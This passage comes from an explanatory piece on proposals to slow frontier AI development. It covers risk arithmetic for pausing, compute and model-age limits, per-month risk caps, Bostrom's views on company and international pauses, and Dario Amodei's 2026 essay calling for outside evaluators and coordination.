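compared with 9.8 for pausing and −10 for building at once. Slowing down beats the pause as long as it lowers the highest credible risk from 10% to below about 7.3%. A follower of maximin sees no advantage in it, because the careful route can still end at −1,000.

The proposals differ in what they slow and who has to check it. Gan describes three from the AI Futures Project besides a full pause. A government could reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves little for making AI more capable. It could instead make companies use nine-month-old models for their AI research, so that AI speeds up its own development less. Or outside assessors could hold each company to a 1% risk of extinction per month. Three companies that stayed exactly at that limit for 18 months would together create about a 42% chance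 of catastrophe, so a monthly limit needs a limit on the total risk as well.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks the leaders are only a few months apart, so the pause couldn't last long. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

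A slowdown is easier to reverse than a release, which gives it some option value, but it isn't automatically temporary. Bostrom compares the decision to launch with getting into cold water, because each time the date arrives, people may decide to wait a little longer. He also fears that enforcing a ban could require a powerful system of control, which might outlast the reason for it. Like a series of releases, a pause needs an end set in advance, either a date or a test that a system could actually pass. If no system could pass the test, the pause would be a permanent ban.

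In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a slowdown of this kind in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". As Gan explains the argument, slower progress could give researchers another year or two to work on alignment, study what happens inside AI models and test them. Amodei also thinks today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. The news agency ANI reported that he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

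Häggström had criticised Amodei earlier in the year for insisting that pushing ahead was the only way to go, so the essay was a real change. But the step Anthropic took alone doesn't slow anything down by itself. Bostrom points out that tests for danger are valuable only if the people in charge let the results affect their decisions. The extra time depends on the other two steps. In Gan's example, a leading country could stop for a year on its own before a rival caught up. A two-year pause would require an agreement with the rival, and a basic agreement would last less than 19 months unless the two countries also verified each other's safety research or found a cheaper way to inspect.
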